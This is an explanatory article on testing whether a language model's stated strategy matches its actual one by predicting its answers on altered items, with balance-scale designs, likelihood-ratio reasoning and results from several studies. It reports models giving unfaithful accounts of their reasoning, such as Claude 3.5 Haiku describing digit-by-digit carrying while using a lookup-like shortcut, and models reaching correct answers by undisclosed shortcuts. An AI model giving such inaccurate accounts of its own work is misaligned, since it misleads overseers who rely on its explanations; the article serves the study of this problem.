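# Testing a model's stated strategy by predicting its behavior on altered items

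## What is being tested, and why prediction is the test

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can usually describe how they reached an answer, but the description may not match the computation that produced it. A researcher can test the description by using it to predict the model's answers to changed versions of the question, then running the model on those versions and comparing its answers with the predictions. The method comes from interpretability research, which tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people.

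Much of the interest concerns benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to measure and compare models. Each question or task is an *item*, and a changed version of it is a *variant*. Researchers often call a variant a "counterfactual" because running the model on it shows what the model would have answered if the input had been different.

### What a correct answer leaves open

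Most benchmarks score only the final answer, but different methods can produce the same answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on giving psychological tests to language models, illustrates the problem with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in its handler's posture. Hans's answers were right, but anyone who concluded from them that he could add would have wrongly predicted that he would still answer correctly with the handler out of sight.

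Language models also take shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quadratic equation meant to test whether a model can derive the roots with the quadratic formula. A model can also try numbers until some of them satisfy the equation. In a case from the paper's data, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one run matched. A person with a computer might well do the same, and how far this counts as cheating is debatable. But a correct answer gets the same score whether the model found it by this search or by the number theory that the item was supposed to test.

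Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had a panel of language models judge how each answer was reached. Among the answers that counted as correct, the panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference) as reached by a shortcut. These figures are rough, because the panel agreed with human experts on only about 75% of a test sample. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they had cleared. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, which seems too strong because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled on that sample, with the panel flagging 32.4% of solutions and the experts 35.2%.

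This evidence is also limited because the judges read the model's written solution, so they could catch a shortcut only if the model had written it down. Sometimes the written steps do not account for the answer, because the steps are wrong and the answer is right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Mahdavi and colleagues checked by hand solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. Newer models may do much better.

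### Stated strategy and actual strategy

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is its *trace*, which most papers call a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. In a typical trace, the model notes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from the Pythagorean theorem, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account the model writes after giving its answer, for instance when a user asks where "30 cm" came from. Only the trace can influence the answer, because the model has already written it when it produces the answer. Both count as an *explanation* when someone reads them as an account of how the model reached its answer.

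A model's *stated strategy* is the method it describes when it explains an answer, and its *actual strategy* is the process that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two differed when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. They traced the computation inside the network and found, according to Barez and colleagues' summary, that the actual strategy combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, including an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which also gives 95.

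*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes the process that produced the answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of the difference in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. The carrying account is highly plausible, since schools teach addition that way, but it is unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose a model answers every question about flight by the rule that all birds can fly, and cites that rule when it answers that penguins can. The explanation is faithful because the model did use the rule, even though the rule is false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the general point that a faithful explanation can accompany an incorrect answer.

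Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine to produce the answer, but not to report every internal computation. Even this standard is hard to meet. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" that is unlikely to be found, and they prefer to measure faithfulness by degrees. For example, an account of 36 + 59 that mentioned both the lookup and the calculation but not how the network combines them would be more faithful than the carrying account and less faithful than a complete one.

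### Why a convincing explanation does not settle it

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that judging an explanation by reading it and asking whether it makes sense measures only its plausibility. A reader who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

The trace for the triangle is a valid derivation, and every line of it is true. But the triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 appears in many textbooks, so a model might recall the 13 and write the theorem around it. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a trace can present *a* valid path to the solution without being *the* computation that the model performed. Occasionally the text reveals the mismatch. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which the model works out the hypotenuse as 16, then continues with 13 and never mentions the correction. When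 the text is consistent throughout, reading it more closely won't show whether the model derived the answer or recalled it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a user study in which participants could not verify the model's solutions themselves. Reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations both made them more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Although the study measured trust in answers rather than in accounts of method, it shows that an explanation can persuade without informing. People's explanations can have the same weakness. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had covertly manipulated.

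Jacovi and Goldberg also give a hypothetical case against judging explanations by whether they help people do their work. In it, a system highlights the words that supposedly drove its decision, but it actually highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight misdescribes how the system works.

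A false explanation has no way to fail these checks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check on an explanation has to be able to refute it, or else almost anything will pass as an explanation. A prediction meets this requirement because the model's next answer may contradict it.

### Eagles, penguins and a sandwich

Most researchers start from an example in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), in which a hypothetical model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. The reader then asks the model the second question. If it answers "no", the model did not apply the rule it stated, or the stated rule was only part of what it applied.

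The reader's prediction is scored against the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the model's explanation implies that it will answer "yes" about penguins, the reader predicts "yes", although the correct answer is "no". A reader who predicts "no" from their own knowledge of penguins is not testing the explanation.

Chen and colleagues also give a real example from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are correct. It implies that pork belly should also be hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked about pork belly, GPT-4 answered "no". The first answer therefore did not come from a general belief about pork in Morocco that the model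 applied wherever it was relevant, and rereading the explanation would not have revealed this.

The test measures *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an observer can use a model's explanation of the original item to predict its answers on variants. The observer is called the *predictor* and may be a person or another model. A model *M* receives an item *x*, answers *y* = *M*(*x*), and gives an explanation *e*. The predictor sees *x*, *y*, *e* and a variant *x*′, and guesses *M*(*x*′). The researcher then runs *M* on *x*′ and compares the result with the guess. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this setup and adds a round in which the predictor does not see *e*, to find out whether the explanation made any difference. The test applies to both post-hoc explanations and traces, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites recent uses on each.

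### From the explained item to its variants

The idea predates chat assistants. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by the principle "you'll know it when you see it". The experiments they proposed as a remedy included two in which people simulate the system. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the system's output, regardless of the true answer. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and says how the input would have to change for the system to produce a different, desired output. They mentioned "related variants" of this second task without describing them, and they ran no experiments of their own.

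Forward simulation is flawed when the predictor is tested on the same item that the explanation is about. An explanation that ends "thus, it might be hard to find a traditional BLT in Casablanca" reveals the model's answer, so the prediction will be correct even if the stated reasoning has nothing to do with the model's actual strategy. Altered items avoid this problem because the explanation of the original item does not contain the model's answer to the altered one.

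Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned this into a working test. They changed the counterfactual task so that participants predicted the system's output on an edit the researchers supplied, instead of inventing an edit themselves. Later work uses this version. They also kept forward simulation, but had participants predict outputs for inputs other than the ones explained. In both tests, participants made predictions without explanations and then again with them, on the same inputs, so that any improvement could be attributed to the explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs between cases the system got right and cases it got wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by just giving the true answer.

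The systems were small neural networks. One classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations came from five algorithmic methods, not from the systems' own words. Across 39 user tests and 2,166 responses, Hase and Bansal found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME, a method that lists the features that most influenced a decision, raised users' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data. A method that shows the stored example most similar to the input raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from about 63%. Hase and Bansal could not distinguish the other effects from zero, but the margins of error were roughly 10 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

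In one failure, the network had rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and a method called Anchor attributed the rating to the word "bittersweet". In the edited review, "teary" replaced that word, and the rating turned negative. Anchor's explanation applied only to text containing "bittersweet", so it gave no basis for predicting the rating of the edited version. Participants who saw explanations of this review, from Anchor or another method, predicted the change in only 7 of 13 responses.

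Participants also rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. The sample was too small to rule out a link, but the result is what one would expect if the ratings measured plausibility.

When a language model writes its own explanation, there is less agreement on what a successful prediction means than on how to run the test. Chen and colleagues classify simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it to measure how useful an explanation is. The choice matters for the earlier example, in which the model said it solved 36 + 59 by carrying. A reader who believed that explanation would predict that the model answers 85 to 47 + 38, and would very probably be right,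 but it is unclear what this would show about how the model solved 36 + 59.

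## How to design items that a false account would get wrong

An answer of 85 to 47 + 38 is weak evidence that a model adds by carrying, as it claims, because every sound method of addition gives 85. A stronger test uses a *discriminating item*, on which the stated strategy and a rival strategy give different answers. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the rule "all birds can fly" as its reason. Asking whether penguins can fly is a discriminating item, because a model that applied the rule would answer "yes" and a model that recalled which birds fly would answer "no". Asking about sparrows would not help, since both models would answer "yes".

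Two sound methods of addition give the same answer to every sum, so only their mistakes distinguish them. Someone who forgets to carry gets 75 for 47 + 38, while someone who estimates badly is more likely to get 84 or 86. The exact wrong answer is therefore worth recording, even though a benchmark would score all of these zero.

### From an explanation to a list of predictions

Balance-scale puzzles are a convenient example because several simple methods solve some versions of them. The scale is a beam on a central pivot, with pegs at equal intervals along each arm. Suppose an item puts four equal weights at distance 3 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right, and asks which side will go down. The model answers "left" and explains that it multiplied the number of weights by the distance on each side, getting 12 on the left and 8 on the right. This method is correct because the products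 measure torque, or turning force, but we don't yet know whether the model used it.

The researcher first restates the explanation as a rule that gives an answer for any arrangement of weights. Here, the rule is that the side with the larger product of weight and distance goes down. Some explanations are too vague to restate this way. For example, "I considered the weights and their distances" fits several methods, so it can't be used to predict the answer to a new item.

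Chen and colleagues had annotators judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, entailed an answer to the variant. The explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" is false, but it entails "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" entails nothing about chopsticks, so the researchers dropped that pairing. They had prompted language models to write variants that the explanations would entail an answer to, but for yes/no questions only 53% to 59% of the variants qualified. Dropping the rest is sensible, since annotators would otherwise have to guess. But a vague explanation can then score well on the few variants it does entail an answer to, so a study should also report how many variants were dropped.

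Next, the researcher lists other methods that would have produced the original answer. In the example, a weight-only rule compares 4 with 2 and gives "left". An addition rule, which adds the number of weights to the distance, compares 7 with 6 and also gives "left". A lucky guess could also have produced "left". A distance-only rule would have given "right", so the original answer already counts against it.

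The researcher then looks for arrangements on which these methods disagree. With three weights at distance 2 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right, the torque rule gives "right" (8 against 6) and the weight-only rule gives "left". The addition rule also gives "right" (6 against 5), so this item can't distinguish it from the torque rule. A better item has three weights at distance 2 on the left and one at distance 6 on the right. The torque rule then gives "balance" (6 against 6), the weight-only rule gives "left", and the addition rule gives "right". An answer of "left" would suggest that the model had used the weight-only rule.

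The researcher should write down all these predictions before running the model, because someone who has seen the answer can often find a reading of the explanation that permits it. The researcher should run each item several times, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and then compare the model's answers with each rule's predictions.

### Siegler's rules for the balance scale

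The design of Robert Siegler's 1976 balance scale study of children's reasoning is still a good model for this kind of test. According to *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007), Siegler interviewed children about their methods and then built problems that could tell those methods apart without relying on what the children said.

Siegler proposed four rules. A child who uses Rule I compares only the numbers of weights. Under Rule II, the child considers distance as well, but only when the numbers are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both and guesses when they point to opposite sides. Rule IV is the torque rule. Siegler's problems fell into six types, three of which are "conflict" problems with more weights on one side and a greater distance on the other. The rules predict these answers:

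| Problem type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance: equal weights, equal distances | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Weight: only the weights differ | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Distance: only the distances differ | wrong ("balance") | correct | correct | correct |
| Conflict-weight: the side with more weights goes down | correct | correct | guess | correct |
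| Conflict-distance: the side with the greater distance goes down | wrong (side with more weights) | wrong (side with more weights) | guess | correct |
| Conflict-balance: the torques are equal | wrong (side with more weights) | wrong (side with more weights) | guess | correct |

The pattern of correct answers across problem types can distinguish rules that produce the same total score. In a test with four problems of each type, a child using Rule II should get 16 of the 24 right. A child using Rule III should also average 16, with 12 from the simple problems and about 4 from guessing among three answers on the conflict problems. But on conflict-weight problems, the child using Rule III, the more advanced rule, should get only about a third right, while the child using Rule II should get them all right.

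McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe how Siegler scored a test of this length in a 1981 monograph. He credited a child with a rule if fewer than four answers departed from its predictions, and about 90% of the children fitted one of the rules. A child who guessed throughout would be credited with Rule I only about once in 16 million tests. The standard leaves less margin between neighboring rules. Rules I and II differ only on the four distance problems, so a child who follows Rule II perfectly has just enough departures from Rule I not to be credited with it.

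A test of this kind also depends on the list of rules the researcher starts with. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* that a fixed list can miss other methods. Siegler's list, for example, left out the addition rule. A child who adds weight and distance gets some conflict problems right and others wrong, which can look like guessing under Rule III. Later researchers found that children of 11 and older often used addition or a related method of trading weight against distance. To detect the addition rule, Hofman and colleagues divided each conflict type into problems that addition solves and problems on which it fails. A child who uses addition should get all of the first group right and all of the second wrong.

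Even a close fit between a rule and a child's answers doesn't show that the child used the rule. When van der Maas and Jansen measured response times, children whose answers fitted Rule II spent unexpectedly long on conflict problems. Rule II requires only comparing the numbers of weights on these problems, and Jansen and colleagues infer that distance plays a larger part than it does in Siegler's version of the rule. McClelland and Jenkins report that a small neural network trained on the task, with none of the rules programmed into it, reproduced the main features of Siegler's findings.

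### An early test of language models

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) applied the same kind of design to language models, using a test set called HANS. The strongest system tested was BERT, a Google model much smaller than the ones behind today's chat assistants, so the scores are no guide to current models. The systems also did not explain their answers, and the researchers supplied the suspected strategies themselves.

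The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a system can get this right by understanding the grammar or by noticing that all the main words of the second sentence appear in the first. Swapping the roles in the first sentence gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge, so a system that only matches words would get it wrong.

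McCoy and colleagues tested three such shortcuts. Under the broadest, a sentence implies anything that can be built from its words. Under a narrower one, it implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the narrowest, it implies only the complete grammatical units within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

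"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tests whether language inference systems rely on shortcuts, the broadest of which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. There was reason to suspect this, because 2,158 examples in the systems' training data agreed with the broadest shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. For each shortcut, the paper uses 5,000 generated examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer and 5,000 on which it fails. The sentences were worded to stay plausible when the roles were swapped, because a system might otherwise reject "The book read the student" just for being odd.

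All four systems did almost perfectly where the shortcuts worked. Where the shortcuts failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. A score this far below chance is much more informative than a score near 50%, which might only mean that the items were too hard. The systems also scored high on the ordinary test, which includes many pairs with a different answer, so they can't have produced these results by answering "implies" to everything.

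Even the broadest shortcut, which looks only at shared words, described BERT only roughly. BERT scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But it scored 39% on sentences such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", where the question was whether the actor saw the doctor. A system using the shortcut would have failed both types equally. Averaging the scores across sentence types would have hidden this difference.

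### How much ten answers can show

A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of such evidence by comparing how probable the observed answers are under two hypotheses. Take the item with three weights at distance 2 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right, with a prompt that allows only "left" or "right". The torque rule gives "right" and the weight-only rule gives "left". Assume that a model using either rule gives the opposite answer by mistake on 10% of items. The researcher runs ten independent items of this kind, and the model answers nine as the torque rule predicts.

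If the model uses the torque rule, each matching answer has a probability of 0.9 and the exception has a probability of 0.1. If it uses the weight-only rule, these probabilities are reversed. The likelihood ratio is

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.1⁹ × 0.9) = 9⁸ ≈ 43 million

in favor of torque. Against a model that guesses, the ratio is much smaller:

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 40.

The gap exists because a weight-only model would rarely give the torque answer, whereas a guesser gives it half the time. Each match therefore multiplies the ratio by 9 against the weight-only account but by only 1.8 against guessing. If "balance" were allowed as a third answer, a guesser would match only a third of the time. The same nine matches would then give a ratio of about 1,100 against guessing.

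If the assumed slip rate is 20%, the ratio against weight-only falls to about 65,000, which is still strong evidence against that rule, and the ratio against guessing falls to about 27. A lack of independence between items could matter more. If the torque answer is "right" on all ten items, a model that habitually answers "right" will also match the predictions. Mirroring half the items, so that their torque answer is "left", fixes this. Filion and Sirois (2021) also made mirrored versions of their problems for children in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*.

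The addition rule survives the test completely on the item above, because it also gives "right". So do many methods that weigh the two differences unequally. Hofman and colleagues describe a whole family of them, in which a child computes

*θ* = *α*Δ*w* + (1 − *α*)Δ*d*.

Here Δ*w* is the difference in the number of weights between the two sides, Δ*d* is the difference in distance, and *α* is how much the child relies on weight. If *θ* is large enough in either direction, the child names a side, and otherwise the child answers "balance". The addition rule is the case where *α* is one half.

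A researcher can test the whole family with two items. The first is the familiar one, with three weights at distance 2 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right. The second has two weights at distance 3 on the left and one at distance 5 on the right. In both, the right side has one fewer weight and two more units of distance, so a model that uses this formula with fixed settings must give the same answer to both, apart from slips. The torque rule gives "right" for the first item (6 on the left, 8 on the right) and "left" for the second (6 on the left, 5 on the right).

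An item on which two rules predict the same answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence for one rule over the other. The torque and weight-only rules agree in this way on the original item, which has four weights at distance 3 against two at distance 4. A thousand more items like it would still give a ratio of 1, even if the torque rule correctly predicted the model's answer to every one.

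These items can't rule out a rule such as "torque, except at distances above 6", because none of them uses a distance above 6. Adding items at distances 7 and 8 would still leave "torque, except at distances above 8" untested. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) acknowledge the same limitation in their own tests, even though these include inputs chosen to break a rule. A model that seems to check for the word "lizard" could be checking for either "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk".

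No finite set of items can rule out every such exception. The reason to doubt the remaining ones is that they were improbable before the test. The odds between two hypotheses after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is 1 when both hypotheses predict the same answers on every item. A researcher who starts out thinking the exception above distance 6 is a thousand times less likely than the plain torque rule will therefore think the same after a test with no items above that distance. This is reasonable when nothing in the task suggests an exception, but less so when the training examples might have stopped at distance 6.

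### When a prediction fails

Suppose the model matches the torque rule on only six of the ten items. Its explanation may be false, or it may have followed the rule and made arithmetic mistakes. The simplest way to reduce such mistakes is to use small numbers. The researcher can also estimate how often they occur by telling the model to apply the torque rule to the same ten items and counting its errors. If it makes only one error, arithmetic mistakes are unlikely to explain the four mismatches.

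Items on which all the rules agree cannot separate the rules, but they are still useful because a model that misses many of them may have misread the task. Fixed answer options can hide such a misunderstanding. Filion and Sirois asked children to predict how each arm of the scale would move separately, and 9 of the 20 children aged four and five gave physically impossible answers, mostly that both arms would go down. The usual choice of "left", "right" or "balance" would have forced these children to give a physically possible one. A few open-ended items can reveal whether a language model has a similar problem.

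Where to set the limit on slips is a harder matter. Siegler's allowance of fewer than four was a convention. Jansen and colleagues recommend *latent class analysis*, a statistical method that estimates how many distinct patterns of answering a group contains and how consistently its members follow them. In Hofman and colleagues' version, the probability of a set of answers *r*₁, *r*₂, … is

*P*(*r*) = Σ*c* *P*(*c*) × Π*i* *P*(*r*ᵢ | *c*),

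where *P*(*c*) is the share of respondents in class *c*, and *P*(*r*ᵢ | *c*) is the probability that a member of that class gives answer *r*ᵢ to item *i*. The sum runs over the classes and the product over the items. The method can find an unlisted rule as well as an error rate, but it needs many respondents. Hofman and colleagues fitted it to two groups of about 800 children each. A study of one language model has only one respondent, unless the researcher is willing to treat separate runs as separate respondents.

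Another check is which wrong answers the model gives. A model that uses torque nine times in ten and the weight-only rule once in ten would produce the same 90% match as one that always uses torque but makes arithmetic slips. Filion and Sirois describe Siegler's later view that a child may have several strategies available at once, and a language model might too. Three weights on the left at distance 2 balance one on the right at distance 6. On this item, errors from the weight-only rule would always be "left", while arithmetic slips should produce a mixture of "left" and "right".

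A prediction from a true explanation can also fail because the model lacks relevant knowledge. Chen and colleagues note that a model might really apply "Omnivores can use chopsticks" and still answer "no" about pigs because it has not learned that pigs are omnivores. They considered checking the model's knowledge for every variant but judged it too slow and difficult, so their annotators relied on ordinary human knowledge. The check is practical for a small set of discriminating items, since the researcher can ask the model in a separate conversation whether pigs are omnivores and drop the variant if it answers incorrectly. McCoy and colleagues addressed the problem when choosing their verbs. To handle some of their sentences, such as "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", a system had to have learned that "believed" can introduce a whole clause. They therefore used only verbs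 that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each construction they tested.

An ambiguous explanation causes a different problem, because the prediction may come from the reader's interpretation. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model answers that a monkey would not outlive a human and cites average lifespans of 20 and 80 years. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it showed that the model compares lifespans, while others disagreed because it gave no lifespan for either animal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached about 0.50 on yes/no questions and only 0.27 when predicting which of two replies a model would prefer.

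Because a model's explanation may be ambiguous, several people should derive the predictions separately, without seeing the model's answers, and keep the variants on which they agree. Frequent disagreement is also a finding, because an explanation that careful readers apply in opposite ways does not describe a definite strategy. Asking the model to clarify is less reliable, since the clarification is a new post-hoc explanation and may describe a method the model made up when asked.

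Chen and colleagues also checked that their procedure could recognize a bad explanation. On questions that a model had answered correctly, they made it explain the answer it had rejected. Predictions from these forced explanations came true 38.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for its normal explanations. A gap this large makes it unlikely that the predictions depended only on the annotators' own beliefs. The check is still crude, because a forced explanation supports the wrong answer. It doesn't test the subtler case of an explanation that supports the right answer by a method the model did not use.

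The last common cause of failure is random variation between runs. Chat assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same item differently each time. The researcher should therefore repeat the original item as well as the variants. If the model gives its original answer in only seven runs out of ten, a single mismatch on a variant is weak evidence against its stated strategy. The model's explanation may also vary, citing torque in one run and addition in another, and a prediction drawn from one explanation should not count for or against the other. Sherburn and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness by making the model choose its most probable word at each step. This makes a result easier to reproduce but hides how close the model came to answering differently.

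Repeated runs also cannot replace different items. Ten runs of one arrangement show how reliably the model answers that arrangement, but the likelihood ratio of 43 million required ten independent arrangements. Studies of children also compare the first and second halves of a test. Jansen and colleagues report that children who used Rule I kept the same pattern in both halves, while some who used Rule II alternated between Rules II and III. If a language model's answers fit the torque rule in one half and the weight-only rule in the other, more runs will not remove the difference, and the researcher should look for the feature of the items that makes the model switch.

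## How often predictions drawn from explanations come true

Measuring how reliable a model's explanations are in general requires testing hundreds of them, and designing discriminating items by hand takes time. Chen and colleagues automated much of the work by having language models write the variants, then measured how often predictions came true for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. Both are now several generations old, so the percentages are no guide to current models, but later studies have built on the method.

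### Scoring the predictions

For each explanation of a yes/no answer, the researchers generated ten variants of the question. For each variant, a predictor chose "yes", "no" or, in effect, "cannot tell", and the researchers dropped those that got the last response.

Chen and colleagues let their human predictors look up facts that an explanation left out. In one example, a model answers that Olympus Mons, a mountain on Mars, would stick out of the Mariana Trench, explaining that the mountain is about 22 km tall and the trench about 11 km deep. The variant replaces the Mariana Trench with the Japan Trench. The explanation doesn't include the Japan Trench's depth, so the predictor looks it up, finds that it is about 8 km, and predicts that the model will answer "yes".

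*Simulation precision* is the share of predictions, leaving out "cannot tell", that match the model's real answers. Let *K* be the set of variants kept, |*K*| their number, *h*(*x*′) the answer that the predictor infers for variant *x*′, and *M*(*x*′) the model's answer. Then

precision = (1 / |*K*|) × Σ 1[*h*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*′)],

where the sum runs over *K* and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

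A narrow explanation can be precise without telling the reader much. "Muslims do not consume pork" bears on fewer questions than "humans do not consume meat". Chen and colleagues therefore also measure *simulation generality*, which is higher when the kept variants differ more from one another:

generality = 1 − (1 / (|*K*|(|*K*| − 1))) × Σ *α*(*x*′, *x*″).

Here *α* is the similarity of two variants, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different variants in *K*.

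Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, and the generator writes these five variants:

| Variant | Prediction | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can penguins fly? | yes | no | miss |
| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes | match |
| Could a pigeon fly over a fence? | yes | yes | match |
| Could a robin reach a rooftop? | yes | yes | match |
| Can bats fly? | cannot tell | yes | dropped |

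Three of the four remaining predictions match, so precision is 75%. One of the paper's similarity measures, used to calculate generality, divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "can" and "a". The penguin and sparrow questions share one of three distinct words ("fly"), and each shares one of four with the pigeon question. The robin question shares none with the others. The average similarity over the six pairs is (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 6 ≈ 0.14, so generality is about 1 − 0.14 = 0.86.

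The explanation gave the wrong prediction on the only discriminating item in the set, although both scores look respectable. The three correct predictions were on questions that any competent model would answer "yes". Generality doesn't show this, or how many variants were kept. Precision and generality would both be perfect if the set contained only the sparrow and robin questions.

Generality also depends heavily on the similarity measure. On the study's yes/no variants, it was 0.66 by shared words, 0.73 by shared runs of words, and 0.30 by a measure that compares numerical representations of the sentences, so the figures are useful only for comparing sets scored in the same way. By all three measures, the variants were more diverse than those from Polyjuice, an earlier program that edits a question without using the explanation. But they were hardly more likely to support a prediction,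 with 58.7% remaining after screening, compared with 55.9% of Polyjuice's.

### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The yes/no questions came from StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that take several facts to answer, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Three crowdworkers judged each variant, and all had passed a qualifying test by answering at least 9 of 11 questions correctly.

The other dataset, Stanford Human Preference, pairs an online post with two replies, and the model has to choose the more helpful reply. In an example from the prompts, someone asks about adding blueberries to a pound cake. One reply gives instructions, and the other says that its writer would like to know too. The model chooses the instructions and explains that they are more specific. A reader would then expect it to choose the more specific reply when a post asks about printing T-shirts. On this dataset, GPT-4 made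 the predictions instead of humans.

Chen and colleagues report these precision scores:

| Model | Explanation | Yes/no questions | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | trace | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | post-hoc | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | trace | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | post-hoc | 83.9% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's by about 5.5 points on the yes/no questions and 6.5 on the preference data. Chen and colleagues caution that the two models may differ in many ways besides size, so the gap doesn't show that larger models explain themselves better.

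The researchers had expected traces to do better than post-hoc explanations, since a model writes its trace first and can use it to reach the answer. But averaged over the two models, the differences were too small to matter. Post-hoc explanations did better by 1.2 points on the yes/no questions, and traces did better by 1.3 on the preference data. (The paper's text swaps these two results, as its table shows.)

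Newer results are mixed, and whether traces help more seems to depend on the task. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* returned to StrategyQA in 2026 and again found no clear advantage for traces. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same two researchers, used questions about short passages of text and three small open models. Seeing a trace raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, compared with only 3 to 4 points for a post-hoc explanation.

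Average precision was higher on the preference data than on StrategyQA (89.0% against 79.8%), even though the models did worse on the preference task itself. Their choices agreed with the human preference 66.7% of the time, while 75.9% of their StrategyQA answers were correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that precision depends on how complex the model's decision process is rather than how hard the task is. A simpler explanation is that the replies in the generated variants may have been easier to tell apart than the originals. In the T-shirt example, one reply describes a printing method in detail and the other recommends looking on YouTube, so almost any judge would choose the first. Another is that the predictor, GPT-4, may share the tastes of the models it was predicting, especially when it was predicting its own choices.

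For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked people to answer StrategyQA questions, explain their answers, and then answer variants. Predictions from these explanations came true 91.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's explanations of the same questions. People therefore seem to have been more consistent with their explanations, but the comparison may have favored them, because someone who has just written an explanation may remember it and try to stay consistent, while the model answered each variant as a new question.

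### What 80% means on a yes/no question

The average precision of 79.8% is well above the 50% expected from random guessing, but it may be only four points above what a well-informed predictor could have achieved without reading the explanations. On a yes/no question, someone who always predicts the correct answer will match the model exactly when the model is correct. The models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so if the variants were about as hard, this predictor would have matched about 76% of the models' answers.

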